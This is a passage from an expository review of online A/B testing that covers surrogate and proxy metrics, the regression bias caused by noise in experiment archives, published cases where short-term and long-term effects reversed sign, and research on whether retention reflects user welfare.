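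Hartog and colleagues therefore treat each finished experiment as one data point. They select the past experiments whose early effects are most similar to those of the new test, and fit a regression that predicts the day-55 effect from the early effects. The method doesn't require surrogacy, because the past experiments also kept the change in place. It assumes instead that the new experiment resembles the earlier ones. The selection of similar experiments matters, because for about 77% of some 1,000 metrics, the link between early and late effects differed significantly between the 50 closest experiments and the rest. The method also needs many finished long tests. A regression on 20 daily effects requires more than 20 tests, and reliable estimates usually take many more.

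## Learning a surrogate from data

A surrogate index needs weights, such as how many extra days of viewing to expect in month six for each extra day of viewing now. Companies can learn these weights from ordinary users' records or from past experiments. Ordinary users' records are plentiful, but they mix the effect of early activity with the effects of other traits that active people have. Experiments avoid that problem, but few run long enough to measure the later outcome.

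### Weights from user records

In a video service's records, people with plenty of free time watch on many days both now and in month six, so early viewing predicts later viewing. But a reminder that brings everyone back for one extra day gives nobody more free time, so it may add nothing in month six. Adjusting for known differences between users does not reliably solve this problem, and at Pandora, estimates that made such adjustments were still biased.

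An index built from records can also make effect estimates look more certain than they are. If the short-term measures explain 10% of the variance in the later outcome, the index has a tenth of the outcome's variance. The standard error of an effect estimated with the index is then √0.1, or about 32%, of the standard error from measuring the outcome itself. Weaker measures therefore give narrower confidence intervals, which account for chance but not for confounding.

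*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) shows that such intervals can fail badly. Chen hid some of the purchases in an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers and forecast the effect on purchases from earlier behaviour. The forecasts were off by 24.9%, and their 95% intervals contained the right answer only 7.2% of the time. A check that compared the index with the purchases still visible flagged a problem in only 11% of the trials. The same check did detect the failure in an advertising experiment with 14 million users.

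When some users' outcomes are already known, Chen recommends using them to correct the forecast:

effect ≈ effect among users with known outcomes + λ × (predicted effect among all users − predicted effect among users with known outcomes)

λ is larger when the predictions are better. If the prediction model is wrong, the same error enters both terms in the brackets and cancels on average. The method suits a test in which people join over several weeks and their outcomes arrive two weeks later. It assumes that early joiners resemble later ones, and it cannot help a two-week test of a six-month outcome, because no outcomes have arrived yet.

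### Weights from past experiments

Random assignment gives both groups the same mix of busy and idle people, so a company can learn the weights by fitting a line to the short-run and long-run effects from its completed long tests. DoorDash's researchers did much the same. Participants in the 2026 workshop broadly agreed that companies should learn surrogates this way whenever they can.

Most companies have too few long tests to learn a surrogate from them, especially since the tests should resemble the change under study. Sigerson and colleagues warn that a surrogate learned from notification tests could be very misleading for a change to a ranking algorithm.

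The available long tests are also a selected sample, because teams usually stop tests with very large effects early, especially clearly harmful ones. Forecasting the long-term effect of a change with a large short-term effect therefore requires extrapolation, and the company has more evidence about how gains develop than about how losses do. Using the same weights for gains and losses assumes that a surrogate predicts harm as accurately as benefit.

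### Noise that looks like a relationship

Even a company with hundreds of long tests can get the wrong answer by regressing long-run effects on short-run effects. In one test, the treatment group may by chance have slightly more keen users than the control group. Keen users visit more now and keep using the product for longer, so both estimated effects come out too high. In another test, the treatment group may have fewer keen users, and both estimates come out too low. Across many tests, these errors produce a positive slope even if none of the changes had any effect.

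Analysts can see this with placebo tests. They take real experiments and randomly reshuffle which users count as treated, so every true effect is zero. The estimated effects on any two related metrics still show a strong relationship across the placebo tests.

Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, explain the bias by splitting the covariance of the measured effects in two. One part is the covariance of the true effects. The other is the covariance of the chance errors, which shrinks in proportion to the number of users per test. With a single short-term measure, it follows that

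estimated slope = w × true slope + (1 − w) × slope across users

where w is the share of the variation in measured short-run effects that comes from real effects. In placebo tests w is zero, so the regression returns the slope across users, the same confounded number that the company ran experiments to avoid.

This mistake can reverse the sign of the estimated slope. Suppose readers who click more also stay longer, with a slope of 0.5 across users. But most changes that raise clicks do so with clickbait, so the true slope between effects on clicks and effects on how long readers stay is −0.2. If half of the variation in measured click effects is noise, the estimated slope is 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.15, and a team using this estimate would reward clickbait. Adding more tests of the same size makes the estimate more precise but leaves it centred on +0.15.

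Real data show the same pattern. Bibaut and colleagues plotted a short-term metric against a long-term one for 96 comparisons from Netflix experiments. When they cut each experiment down to one million users, the slope was about 50% larger than with 15 million.

### Three remedies

Larger tests reduce the noise directly. With ten times as many users per test in the clickbait example, w rises from 50% to 91% and the estimated slope becomes −0.14. But tests compete for the same users, so few companies can enlarge all of them.

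Using data the company already has, an analyst can randomly split each test's users into halves and pair the short-run effect from one half with the long-run effect from the other. Because the halves contain different people, a chance excess of keen users in one doesn't affect the other. This removes the false relationship, but noise in the short-run effect still makes the fitted line too flat. Dividing by the covariance between the two halves' short-run effects, instead of the variance, corrects this because the covariance contains only real variation. The jackknife version that Bibaut and colleagues describe leaves out one user at a time, which wastes less data but requires heavy computation on individual records.

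The third remedy is to estimate the noise and subtract it. In the clickbait example, suppose the true click effects and the noise each have a variance of 1, so the measured variance is 2. The measured covariance is 0.30. The noise contributes a covariance of 0.50, which the company can estimate precisely from millions of users. Subtracting the noise leaves a covariance of −0.20 and a variance of 1, which gives the true slope of −0.2. At Netflix, this correction cut the median error in the covariance by about 63%. The researchers had no independent measure of the true covariance, so they used the corrected figure from the full-sized tests as their benchmark, which may make the method look more accurate than it is.

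If changes also affect the outcome by routes that bypass the surrogate, the subtraction still works as long as the size of the bypassing effect is unrelated to how much the changes move the surrogate. The slope then describes only the part of the effect that passes through the surrogate.

Other companies have built versions of the same idea. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) fits a statistical model to 307 tests of a recommendation system at Google. The model treats each measured effect as a true effect plus noise of known size, and estimates how the true effects vary together. Sigerson and colleagues cite 2026 work by Day and colleagues at Meta, who use past experiments to build a model that predicts long-term changes. *Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Inference with Many Weak Instruments* (2025) extends the approach to nonlinear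 relationships.

A company that only wants to rank candidate metrics sometimes does better by leaving the noise in. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) gives an example with two candidates. Metric A has a true covariance with the long-term metric of 1.0 and a noise covariance of 1.0, and metric B has 0.8 and 0.4. Without correction, the totals are 2.0 and 1.2, a gap of 0.8. A perfect correction shrinks the gap to 0.2, but the uncertainty from having few experiments is as large as before, so the company would need 16 times as many experiments to rank the two as reliably.

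Provenzano tested this on 262 experiments and 69 candidate metrics at Zalando, an online fashion retailer. Candidates with more shared noise also tended to track the long-term metric better when measured on separate halves of the customers (rank correlation 0.65). In simulations based on these data, the uncorrected method ordered 81.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 73.0% and 64.3% for two methods that removed the shared noise completely. Without shared noise in the simulation, the uncorrected method ordered 60.2% correctly.

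The disagreement with Netflix depends on whether metrics that are correlated across users are also correlated across changes. They are at Zalando but not in the clickbait example. Data quality also matters. Only about 10% of the variation in Zalando's measured effects on the long-term metric was real, so its archive held little information. On real held-out experiments, the methods ranked much as the simulation predicted, but no single difference between them was statistically significant.

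### The best proxy depends on the size of the test

A proxy can fail because its true effects do not follow those of the long-term metric or because a test measures it too noisily. Tripuraneni and colleagues combine the two in one number:

proxy quality = alignment / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true effects)

Alignment is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the long-term metric. Suppose clicks have an alignment of 0.5 and return visits 0.9. In a test with 1 million users, the noise variance is 0.2 times the variance of the true effects for clicks and 8 times for return visits. With 20 million users, both ratios are one-twentieth as large.

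| Users in the test | Quality of clicks | Quality of return visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 20 million | 0.50 | 0.76 |

The company should use clicks in the small test and return visits in the large one. Tripuraneni and colleagues choose a weighted mixture of metrics for each test, with more weight on the noisier but better-aligned ones as the test grows.

If true effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the measured proxy has the same sign as the true long-term effect with probability 1/2 + arcsin(quality)/π, which is 65% for clicks in the small test. On Google tests not used to train the model, the adaptive mixture reached a quality of 0.302, compared with 0.279 for an earlier method with fixed weights and 0.258 for the best single metric. These correspond to the right sign about 60%, 59% and 58% of the time. The improvement is small, and even the best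 proxy often has the wrong sign, although many of the effects it gets wrong are close to zero.

Sometimes a test does record the main metric, but too noisily to decide on it alone. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes deciding on a weighted average of the proxy and the main metric (the "north star"). Chou applied this to 15 tests with 50 treatment groups at Netflix, using clicks as the proxy and plays as the main metric. About 60% of the groups had a significant effect on clicks and only 25% on plays. The best weights depended on the number of users per group:

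| Users per group | Weight on clicks | Weight on plays |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 million | 100% | 0% |
| 5 million (typical) | 52% | 48% |
| 25 million | about 10% | about 90% |

Above about 2 million users per group, the blend had a higher expected return than either metric alone. Below that, it was the same as using clicks alone. These returns come from a model fitted to the same 15 tests, so a new set of tests would be a stronger check. In Chou's simulations, relying on a proxy alone produced a higher rate of false wins as tests grew, because larger tests detect smaller movements in the proxy, including those that do nothing for the main metric. Blending reduces this risk, but it helps with noise and not with delay, because the test must be able to record the main metric.

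### Judging a surrogate by its decisions

Many companies judge a surrogate by the decisions it leads to, because forecast accuracy alone doesn't show how useful it is. If a surrogate doubles every effect, its forecasts are poor, but a team that releases every change with a positive forecast would still make the right decisions. A surrogate with a typical error of 0.1 points is accurate by most standards, but it is nearly useless if most changes move the outcome by 0.02 points.

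One simple check is to count how often the surrogate and the long-run outcome lead to the same decision. Two organisations at the 2026 workshop reported that surrogates learned from user records did well on this check despite their bias. Sigerson and colleagues caution that such checks often have little power to detect a failure, because companies have few long tests to compare against.

Counting agreements treats a mistake on a tiny effect like a mistake on a huge one. Netflix's *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* adds up the gain in the main metric that each rule would have produced. The researchers chose 123 past tests of product changes, such as improvements to recommendations, and compared three rules:

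- The existing rule released the version with the largest statistically significant gain in the current proxy.
- The second rule did the same with a new proxy, a weighted combination of several metrics.
- The third released the version with the largest gain in the new proxy, provided that either proxy showed a significant gain.

The third rule looked far better than the second when they chose winners and measured gains on the same users, but the two were about equal under cross-validation, which uses separate users for each step. Provenzano found a similar distortion at Zalando. Scoring decisions on the same customers whose data had determined them raised the apparent reward of the uncorrected method from 0.249 to 0.562.

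The third rule would have increased the total gain by about 33% over the existing rule. The p-values were between 0.07 and 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold, and the researchers had also tried other rules that they did not report. They recommended the change anyway because the possible gain was large and the cost of switching was modest, and Netflix adopted it. This is a sensible way to choose when the company has to use one of the two rules. But the score includes only outcomes recorded during the past tests, so it would not reflect any harm that appeared later.

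### Why autosurrogates are hard to beat

The simplest surrogate is the autosurrogate, the short-run version of the long-run metric. Workshop participants broadly agreed that more elaborate surrogates often fail to improve on it. One reason is that the autosurrogate overlaps with the long-run metric. If the goal is average daily viewing over two months, the first two weeks make up about a quarter of that period.

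Autosurrogates also do well because companies mostly judge surrogates by the decisions they lead to. If every effect doubles between week two and month six, the autosurrogate understates them all by half but still gives each the right sign and ranks them correctly. In the Netflix study of 200 tests, decisions at two weeks and two months agreed 95% of the time, so even a perfect surrogate could have changed only 5% of them.

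An autosurrogate is also easy to explain. Managers usually want to know why a surrogate moved, and this may be unclear when the surrogate is an index of dozens of measures. Participants were sceptical of such indices and said that teams lose trust in a number they cannot interpret.

The autosurrogate does badly when the long-run metric has no useful short-run version. A two-week test cannot count monthly active users, and a two-week count of holiday bookings contains very few events, so a travel site has to use earlier signs of intent, such as searches. The autosurrogate can also mislead when a company can raise revenue now in ways that reduce engagement, because short-run revenue goes up before users leave. Participants also named new products and radical redesigns as cases where it does badly.

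### Gaming and Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target, which is known as Goodhart's law. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) gives the example of using clickbait to raise a site's click-through rate while users become less satisfied.

The workshop's example of a notification every seven days shows how this can make a surrogate learned from experiments fail. Suppose that in past tests, each 1% gain in users active on day 7 came with a 0.8% gain on day 60, because the changes that raised early activity had made the product better. A team then schedules a notification for day 7, and activity that day rises by 3%. The surrogate predicts a 2.4% gain on day 60, but the true gain may be zero if people open the app only to clear the alert.

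None of the three remedies for noise would prevent this error. They improve the estimate of the relationship in past tests, but the new change raises activity in a way that those tests did not include. Random assignment does not help either, because the notification does cause the extra activity on day 7.

A surrogate can become less accurate even if nobody tries to game it. Suppose each change raises the surrogate partly through real improvement, which lasts, and partly through superficial appeal, which does not. If the two parts are uncorrelated and have equal variance across changes, half of any gain in the surrogate lasts on average. Teams then learn that attention-grabbing designs pass tests, and the variance of the superficial part grows to four times that of the real part. Only a fifth of any gain now lasts on average, so a surrogate with the old weights predicts 2.5 times the actual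 lasting gain.

Amudala suggests looking for early signs of gaming by checking whether a proxy moves in the wrong direction for some groups of users. The tests used simulated experiments in which nobody was trying to raise the proxy, so they do not show whether this check would catch gaming.

Workshop participants thought it appropriate for decision-makers to adjust a forecast when they know that a change works differently from past ones. In the notification example, a manager who knows how the team raised day-7 activity has good reason to discount the 2.4%. Companies can also check a surrogate with a few new long tests, far fewer than they would need to learn one from scratch. These tests have to include changes made after teams began targeting the surrogate, because older tests cannot show whether teams have since learned to raise it without improving the product.

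## How often short and long tests disagree

A team that only needs to know whether a change helps or hurts can rely on a two-week test if the short-term and long-term effects have the same sign. The test gives the wrong answer when the effect changes sign, so that an early gain becomes a lasting loss or the reverse. Most professionals who run online experiments think these reversals are rare, although several large companies have seen them.

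### The case for deciding early

Kohavi and colleagues looked for Microsoft experiments in which novelty or primacy had turned a statistically significant effect into a significant effect in the opposite direction, and found none. Significant effects grew more often than they faded, so the researchers saw little value in extending a test that was significantly negative after a couple of weeks. But they do not say how many of their tests ran long enough to show a reversal, and a company that follows their advice will rarely see a losing change recover, because it will have stopped the test.

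Most participants in the 2026 workshop agreed that reversals are uncommon. Sigerson and colleagues cite Google's finding that a short-run effect usually at least has the same sign as the long-run effect. They also cite a YouTube test in which more varied home-page recommendations led more people to watch at least one video a day, an increase that kept growing over more than four months.

Short and long tests can be just as consistent for larger changes. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which summarises a workshop on how platforms rank posts, describes a test in which Facebook gave some users a feed closer to chronological order. They spent 3% less time on the site after ten days, and the gap was still widening when the test ended. In similar tests in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10%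 on Instagram over three months.

### The Netflix comparison

Netflix has published the most systematic evidence. Its researchers used an autosurrogate from the first 14 days to forecast the 63-day effects of 1,098 treatment groups from 200 tests. They reported that conclusions drawn from the forecasts matched those drawn from the full 63 days about 95% of the time.

A change qualified for launch if its gain was statistically significant. The two-week forecast identified 65% of the changes that qualified at 63 days (its recall). Of the changes that qualified under the forecast, 79% also qualified at 63 days (its precision), and none had a significantly negative effect at 63 days.

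For example, suppose that 80 of 1,000 treatment groups have a significant gain at 63 days.

| | Significant gain at 63 days | No significant gain at 63 days |
|---|---|---|
| Launched on the two-week forecast | 52 | 14 |
| Not launched | 28 | 906 |

The two methods agree on 958 of the 1,000 groups, or 96%. But a team that never launched anything would agree with the 63-day results on 920 groups, or 92%. Most of the agreement comes from changes that have no detectable effect at either time, so precision and recall are more informative.

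The 95% agreement figure may conflict with the study's shares of non-significant results, 86.5% and 79%. If these shares describe the same treatment groups under the two methods, at least 7.5% of the groups changed category, so agreement cannot exceed 92.5%. The figures could still be right if the 95% counts only launch decisions, as Sigerson and colleagues describe it, because a team would not launch a change with a significant loss or one with no clear effect.

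The comparison also makes reversals hard to see, because the first 14 days count towards the 63-day outcome. Suppose a change raises viewing by 1% for two weeks and lowers it by 0.2% on every later day. The 63-day average is (14 × 1 − 49 × 0.2)/63, or about +0.07%, which looks like a small gain even though people have been watching less since week three. The average would turn negative only if the later loss exceeded about 0.29%.

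The two measurements come from the same people and share their chance errors, which raises agreement. Chance also lowers it, because some of the launches that the forecast missed were probably borderline. A true effect exactly at the significance threshold reaches significance in only half of repeated tests, even if the effect never changes.

The most reassuring result is that none of the 66 changes launched on the forecast in the example was harmful, although that would still be compatible with a true rate of harmful launches of about 4.5%. Even so, the main drawback of deciding early at Netflix appears to be missed gains, since relying on the forecast would have meant passing over about a third of the changes worth releasing.

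### Tests that changed sign

In one of the clearest counterexamples, Facebook ran a test for more than a year in which one group received only relevant notifications. Sigerson and colleagues report that this group at first spent less time on Facebook than the control group, but more after a year. They do not give the size of either effect. A plausible explanation is that fewer alerts brought people back less often at first, but people kept paying attention to alerts that were usually worth opening.

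A second Facebook experiment did the opposite and removed quality controls. Facebook's ranking formula includes quality terms that push down posts such as clickbait and links to "ad farms", pages that exist mainly to show ads. In the "minimum integrity holdout", a random group of users had fewer of these terms in their ranking. After a month, they were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions (views of posts). After two years, they were less active than other users. Removing the clickbait and ad-farm terms had the biggest impact.

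A team that judged this experiment after a month would have concluded that the quality terms were reducing activity on Facebook. The evidence for the later loss is less direct, because the one-month figures come from an internal Facebook document, while Cunningham and colleagues take the two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. Facebook also kept changing its product during those two years, so the two-year result does not measure the effect of one fixed change.

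YouTube saw a faster reversal when it lowered the ranking of videos that it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Cunningham and colleagues report that watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in a holdout group after three months. YouTube's own account gives a 0.5% rise over two and a half months and does not mention an early fall. Both versions trace back to Cristos Goodrow, who ran the recommendation system. The effect may have gone from −0.5% to +0.5%, or one account may have attached the figure to the wrong period. In both accounts, the final effect was positive.

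YouTube's best-known change is a weaker example. Until 2012 its recommendation system was designed to maximise clicks. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), this greatly increased views, and the team at first saw the increase as a success. Someone looking for footage of a fight might click on a picture of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about it. Each disappointing video still added a view, much as poor results at Bing led people to search again.

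On 15 March 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that people kept watching, and daily views immediately fell by about 20%. In *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), YouTube compared its old measure to counting the shows someone flips past while changing channels. Cunningham and colleagues cite the switch as a short-term drop in clicks followed by a long-term increase in retention, but the YouTube post they cite gives no figure for retention. Business Insider reports that the number of visitors stayed the same.

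Watch time did not reverse either; YouTube said in a 2012 statement that it rose immediately and kept rising. With 20% fewer views, total watch time can rise only if the average view becomes more than 25% longer (1/0.8 = 1.25). Views and watch time therefore moved in opposite directions from the first day, and a longer test would not have settled which one to trust. YouTube changed the whole site at once, so the public figures compare before and after the switch, without a control group.

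### What the reversals have in common

Workshop participants said reversals are more common with changes to content quality or relevance, aggressive monetisation in games, and pricing changes.

Quality reversals can happen because people respond at once to what a page shows them but learn slowly what to expect from it. Participants in the earlier workshop often found that posts with high predicted engagement scored lower on quality. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows get more engagement, even when people say afterwards that they dislike them. A system that demotes such posts therefore loses some clicks immediately and gains only if people come to value the feed more. YouTube, however, says it has no evidence that "borderline" videos, such as those promoting conspiracy theories, are more engaging on average.

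In games, higher prices or more frequent offers raise revenue before they drive players away. Suppose a game earns 30% more from each player after such a change, but the share of players who stay each month falls from 90% to 85%. After n months, monthly revenue from the players present at the start is 1.3 × (0.85/0.90)ⁿ times what it would have been without the change. It is 30% higher at first, falls below the no-change level in the fifth month and is 35% lower after a year.

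Pricing tests can get the sign of an effect wrong even when nobody changes their behaviour over time. Airbnb calls one cause lead-day bias, where lead days are the days between a booking and the stay. Suppose hosts have 100 nights to sell for a date three months away. At $100 a night, guests book 20 of them during a two-week test and 70 in total. At $130, they book 10 during the test and 60 in total. Because the test counts only the earliest bookings, it shows revenue falling 35%, from $2,000 to $1,300, but final revenue rises from $7,000 to $7,800.

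A longer test would correct all three errors, but the time needed differs. Airbnb can calculate the wait from its booking calendar, and a game company can track how many players it loses each month. With content quality, nobody knows in advance how long users will take to notice. Published cases range from one where it took under three months to one where it took somewhere between one month and two years.

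### The argument from rarity

The case for short tests is an argument from rarity. Since reversals have been rare in the tests that companies followed for longer, a team that relies on two-week results will rarely release a harmful change. The conclusion depends on four premises:

- The tests that companies followed are representative of the changes they consider.
- Two months is long enough to count as the long run.
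- Engagement is the outcome that matters.
- Agreement on typical changes carries over to unusual ones.

The tests may not be representative, because companies usually drop a change that looks bad after two weeks. Facebook's notification filter and YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos both looked bad early on, so a team following the usual rule would have dropped them and never learned that the effect turned positive. However, Netflix's 1,098 treatment groups were mostly changes with no clear effect, not just changes that looked good early on. It is therefore reasonable to assume that the tests represent Netflix's ordinary product changes. That assumption is less secure for Facebook or YouTube, where outsiders upload the content and compete for clicks, whereas Netflix chooses its own catalogue.

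Some effects take much longer than two months to appear. The effect of ads on listening at Pandora took more than a year to settle. It only grew over that time, so an early test would have got the sign right. Early tests can get the sign wrong, however, when the same change causes a quick gain and a slow loss.

Suppose clickbait raises activity by 0.4% immediately but gradually drives people away, causing a loss that approaches 1%, with the remaining gap halving every six months. After two months the loss is 0.21%, leaving a net gain of 0.19%. The net effect turns negative between the fourth and fifth months and reaches −0.54% after two years. A comparison of two-week and two-month results would count them as agreeing, because both show a gain.

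Netflix compared an engagement metric with a later value of the same metric, so even perfect agreement would not show whether the extra viewing was good for people. Defenders of engagement metrics can reply that users are free to leave and that those who keep coming back probably value the service. YouTube made a similar argument in 2012, treating more viewing as a sign that viewers were happier. It later decided that "not all watchtime is equal" and began asking people to rate the videos they had watched.

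A low overall reversal rate can hide a high rate among certain kinds of change. Suppose a company runs 10,000 tests a year, 300 of them change content quality, prices or monetisation, and half of those 300 reverse. If only 10 of the other 9,700 reverse, the overall rate is 1.6%, but for the 300 tests the short-term result would predict the direction of the long-term effect no better than chance.

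Rare mistakes can also cancel most of the gains. If short tests favor 100 releases, of which 98 each raise long-term activity by 0.05% and two each lower it by 2%, the tests are right 98% of the time, but the net gain is only 0.9 points instead of 4.9.

The best use of the evidence is probably to keep using short tests for most changes and run longer ones for the risky kinds, which also fits the workshop's findings. This requires teams to recognise a risky change beforehand, which is easy for a price rise and harder for a ranking change. YouTube's engineers, for example, told their system to maximise clicks in order to improve recommendations, and worked out only later that it had favoured misleading videos.

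Workshop participants thought that the public literature overstates reversals because they make more interesting stories than effects that stay the same. This is a good reason not to estimate the rate of reversals from published cases, since nobody knows how many uneventful long tests went unpublished. But reversals can go unpublished too, because a company has little reason to announce that a change it released did harm. Facebook's integrity holdout, for example, became public through an internal document and a journalist's book.

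Published cases and experts' recollections cannot establish how common reversals are. Sigerson and colleagues call for a systematic record of how effects develop, covering typical changes as well as major ones. For such a record to include early losses that turn into gains, a company would have to continue a random sample of its tests for a year, regardless of their two-week results, and accept that some users would be left with versions that appear to be worse.

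## Retention is not the same as user welfare

Even a systematic record of year-long tests would contain only the outcomes companies measure, which are mostly engagement and retention. Engagement is what users do with items, such as clicking on a post or watching a video. Retention is whether they keep coming back, which companies measure by counting sessions or daily and monthly users. User welfare is how well off people are, by their own considered judgement or by outcomes such as health, skill and relationships.

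Suppose someone watches videos on an app for two hours every evening and decides every Sunday to cut down to one. The app records 14 hours of engagement a week and perfect retention. The viewer may be better off with the app than without it, but worse off than with a version that made it easy to stop after an hour. In a test, that version would halve this viewer's engagement.

### Why companies trust retention

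Cunningham and colleagues define retention as a measure of the active choice to use a platform. A misleading picture can get people to click, but those who feel cheated have a reason not to return. On this view, people return to platforms that serve them well. Economists call this reasoning revealed preference because it infers what people value from what they choose.

Experience with ranking gives some support to the idea that retention reflects what users value. Most platforms give up some engagement to show better posts, and experts at the workshop on ranking generally believed that many quality signals raise long-term retention, as they eventually did in tests at Facebook and YouTube. Several platforms also train models to predict whether users would call a post worth their time. They reported that the predictions of at least one such model correlated with long-term retention, though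 those of some others did not, and Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence on this. Workshop participants had also noticed that effortful actions, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, tend to matter more for retention than quick ones.

Retention is therefore probably a better guide than clicks to what users value. But we can infer that returning users are better off only if they would also choose to return when deciding calmly in advance, know what life without the product is like, and could leave without being shut out of something because everyone else stayed.

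### Habit and self-control

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, tested whether people use social media more than they would choose to. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, this group still spent 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which is evidence of habit, meaning that using less now leads people to use less later.

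Another random group received a tool for setting daily time limits on each app, with limits taking effect the next day. Although they weren't paid to use it, 89% did, and their app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. People who could easily limit their own use would have little reason to pay for such a tool.

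The researchers then fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, cause 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimated time was below 10 minutes for 22% of participants and above 100 minutes for 13%. The 16% fall comes directly from the experiment, but the 31% also depends on the model. The researchers had also guided participants through setting their limits, and expect that the tool alone would have had a smaller effect.

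Habit is one reason why early use predicts later use, so it can make a short-term surrogate for retention more accurate without making anyone better off. But habits can also reflect learning that benefits the user, as Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) point out in a later policy brief, also titled *Digital addiction*. They distinguish engaging features, which make people want to allow themselves more use in future, from addictive ones, which people would choose in advance not to have. Both kinds can increase time spent. If automatic playback and a better search tool each raised daily users by 1%, an ordinary test could not distinguish them, but asking users beforehand which features they wanted might.

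People can overuse a product and still be better off with it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost each user about $4.62 over three weeks, or $20.3 billion a year across the United States. Estimates of the total benefit American users get from a single platform, after subtracting what they pay, range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. In Allcott and colleagues' survey, most people thought their phone made their life better, and 19% thought it made it worse.

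### Paying people to leave

Taking a product away from some of its users is a more direct way to find out what it does for them. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. They spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarised. Their well-being, measured by an index of survey answers, rose by 0.09 standard deviations.

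After a month without Facebook, participants used it much less than the control group and placed a lower value on it. If they had already known what Facebook was worth to them, the month away should not have changed their minds. They may have overestimated how much they would miss it, or the break may have weakened a habit, so that Facebook was worth less to them by the end. In either case, the value they put on it beforehand was a poor guide to what they would want after a month away.

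*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reported smaller gains from a larger trial. The researchers worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, and recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. They offered a random 27% of each sample $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for one. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations in the Facebook group and 0.041 in the Instagram group, relative to the one-week groups. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. For comparison, psychological interventions improve emotional state by an average of 0.27 standard deviations.

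These figures compare Facebook and Instagram with whatever people did instead. Phone records showed that most of the time freed by leaving Facebook, and all of it for Instagram, went to other apps. The trial also included only people willing to leave for $25 a week, so it excluded those who valued the platforms most and might have lost the most by leaving. It still weakens the claim that returning to a platform proves benefit, since participants had been spending at least 15 minutes a day on one that, on average, left them feeling slightly worse than the alternatives. They may have accepted that in exchange for news or contact with friends, which the index does not measure.

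### Staying because others stay

These experiments removed one person at a time while that person's friends kept using the platform. Someone who leaves alone loses the platform itself and may also miss invitations, jokes and gossip shared there. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) separated these two losses in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, using experiments with more than 1,000 American college students.

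They first found how much each student would need to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked how much the student would need if all participating students at the same university were also asked to leave. Finally, they asked whether students would pay, or would need to be paid, to have everyone's account deactivated, including their own. They told students that the mass deactivation would go ahead if the study recruited two-thirds of the university. The table shows the averages for account holders.

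| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Payment needed if the others are asked to leave too | $40 | $36 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |
| Share of active users worse off because the product exists | 64% | 48% |

Compared with a world without TikTok, the average user is $28 worse off using it and would be $87 worse off if they alone left (28 + 59). The user is therefore better off staying, even though they would prefer that TikTok did not exist. When asked why they stayed, active users most often cited fear of missing out.

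A company can raise retention in such a market by making it more painful to leave. Suppose a platform starts sending absent users a list of what their friends did without them, which makes leaving feel $10 worse. Staying is now worth $69 more than leaving, so fewer people leave, although no user is better off. The change would look like a success even in a year-long test.

Students may have doubted that the mass deactivation would happen, since on average they put its chances at about 45% for Instagram. Those who thought it more likely valued the platforms even less, which suggests that doubt did not produce the result. Some may have disapproved of technology companies or of other people's phone use. To check this, the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, and students placed a large positive value on having them. A general dislike of technology is therefore an unlikely explanation,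 but a dislike of social media in particular remains possible. College students are also unusually exposed to one another's social lives. The version published in 2025 also finds that welfare is positive by the standard measure and negative when effects on non-users are included.

### The Facebook no-ads group

Since 2013, Facebook has randomly assigned 0.5% of new accounts to a holdout group that sees almost no ads, which allowed researchers to compare how much users valued Facebook after years of seeing ads or almost none. Collis and six co-authors, five of whom worked at Meta during the research, surveyed users from this group and from the rest of Facebook in 2022. The published study covers 53,083 people. Each person received one offer, from $5 to $100 or the local equivalent, to give up Facebook for a month, with a real chance that the company would carry it out.

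In the 2024 working paper, which includes 83 more people, half of the users without ads would have given up Facebook for $31.95, compared with $31.04 for users with ads. The $0.91 difference was not statistically significant, and the 95% interval for the effect of ads runs from a loss of $3.06 to a gain of $1.25. Collis and colleagues suggest that ads annoy users only a little or that useful ads make up for the annoyance.

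Users with ads did spend 9.4% less time on Facebook in the previous week, possibly because ads drew them to other sites. The researchers conclude that time spent is a poor proxy for the effect of ads on welfare, but the data are also compatible with a closer link. If value were proportional to time, 9.4% less time would cut the valuation by about $3.00, which is just inside the interval and below the smallest difference the study could reliably detect, $3.18.

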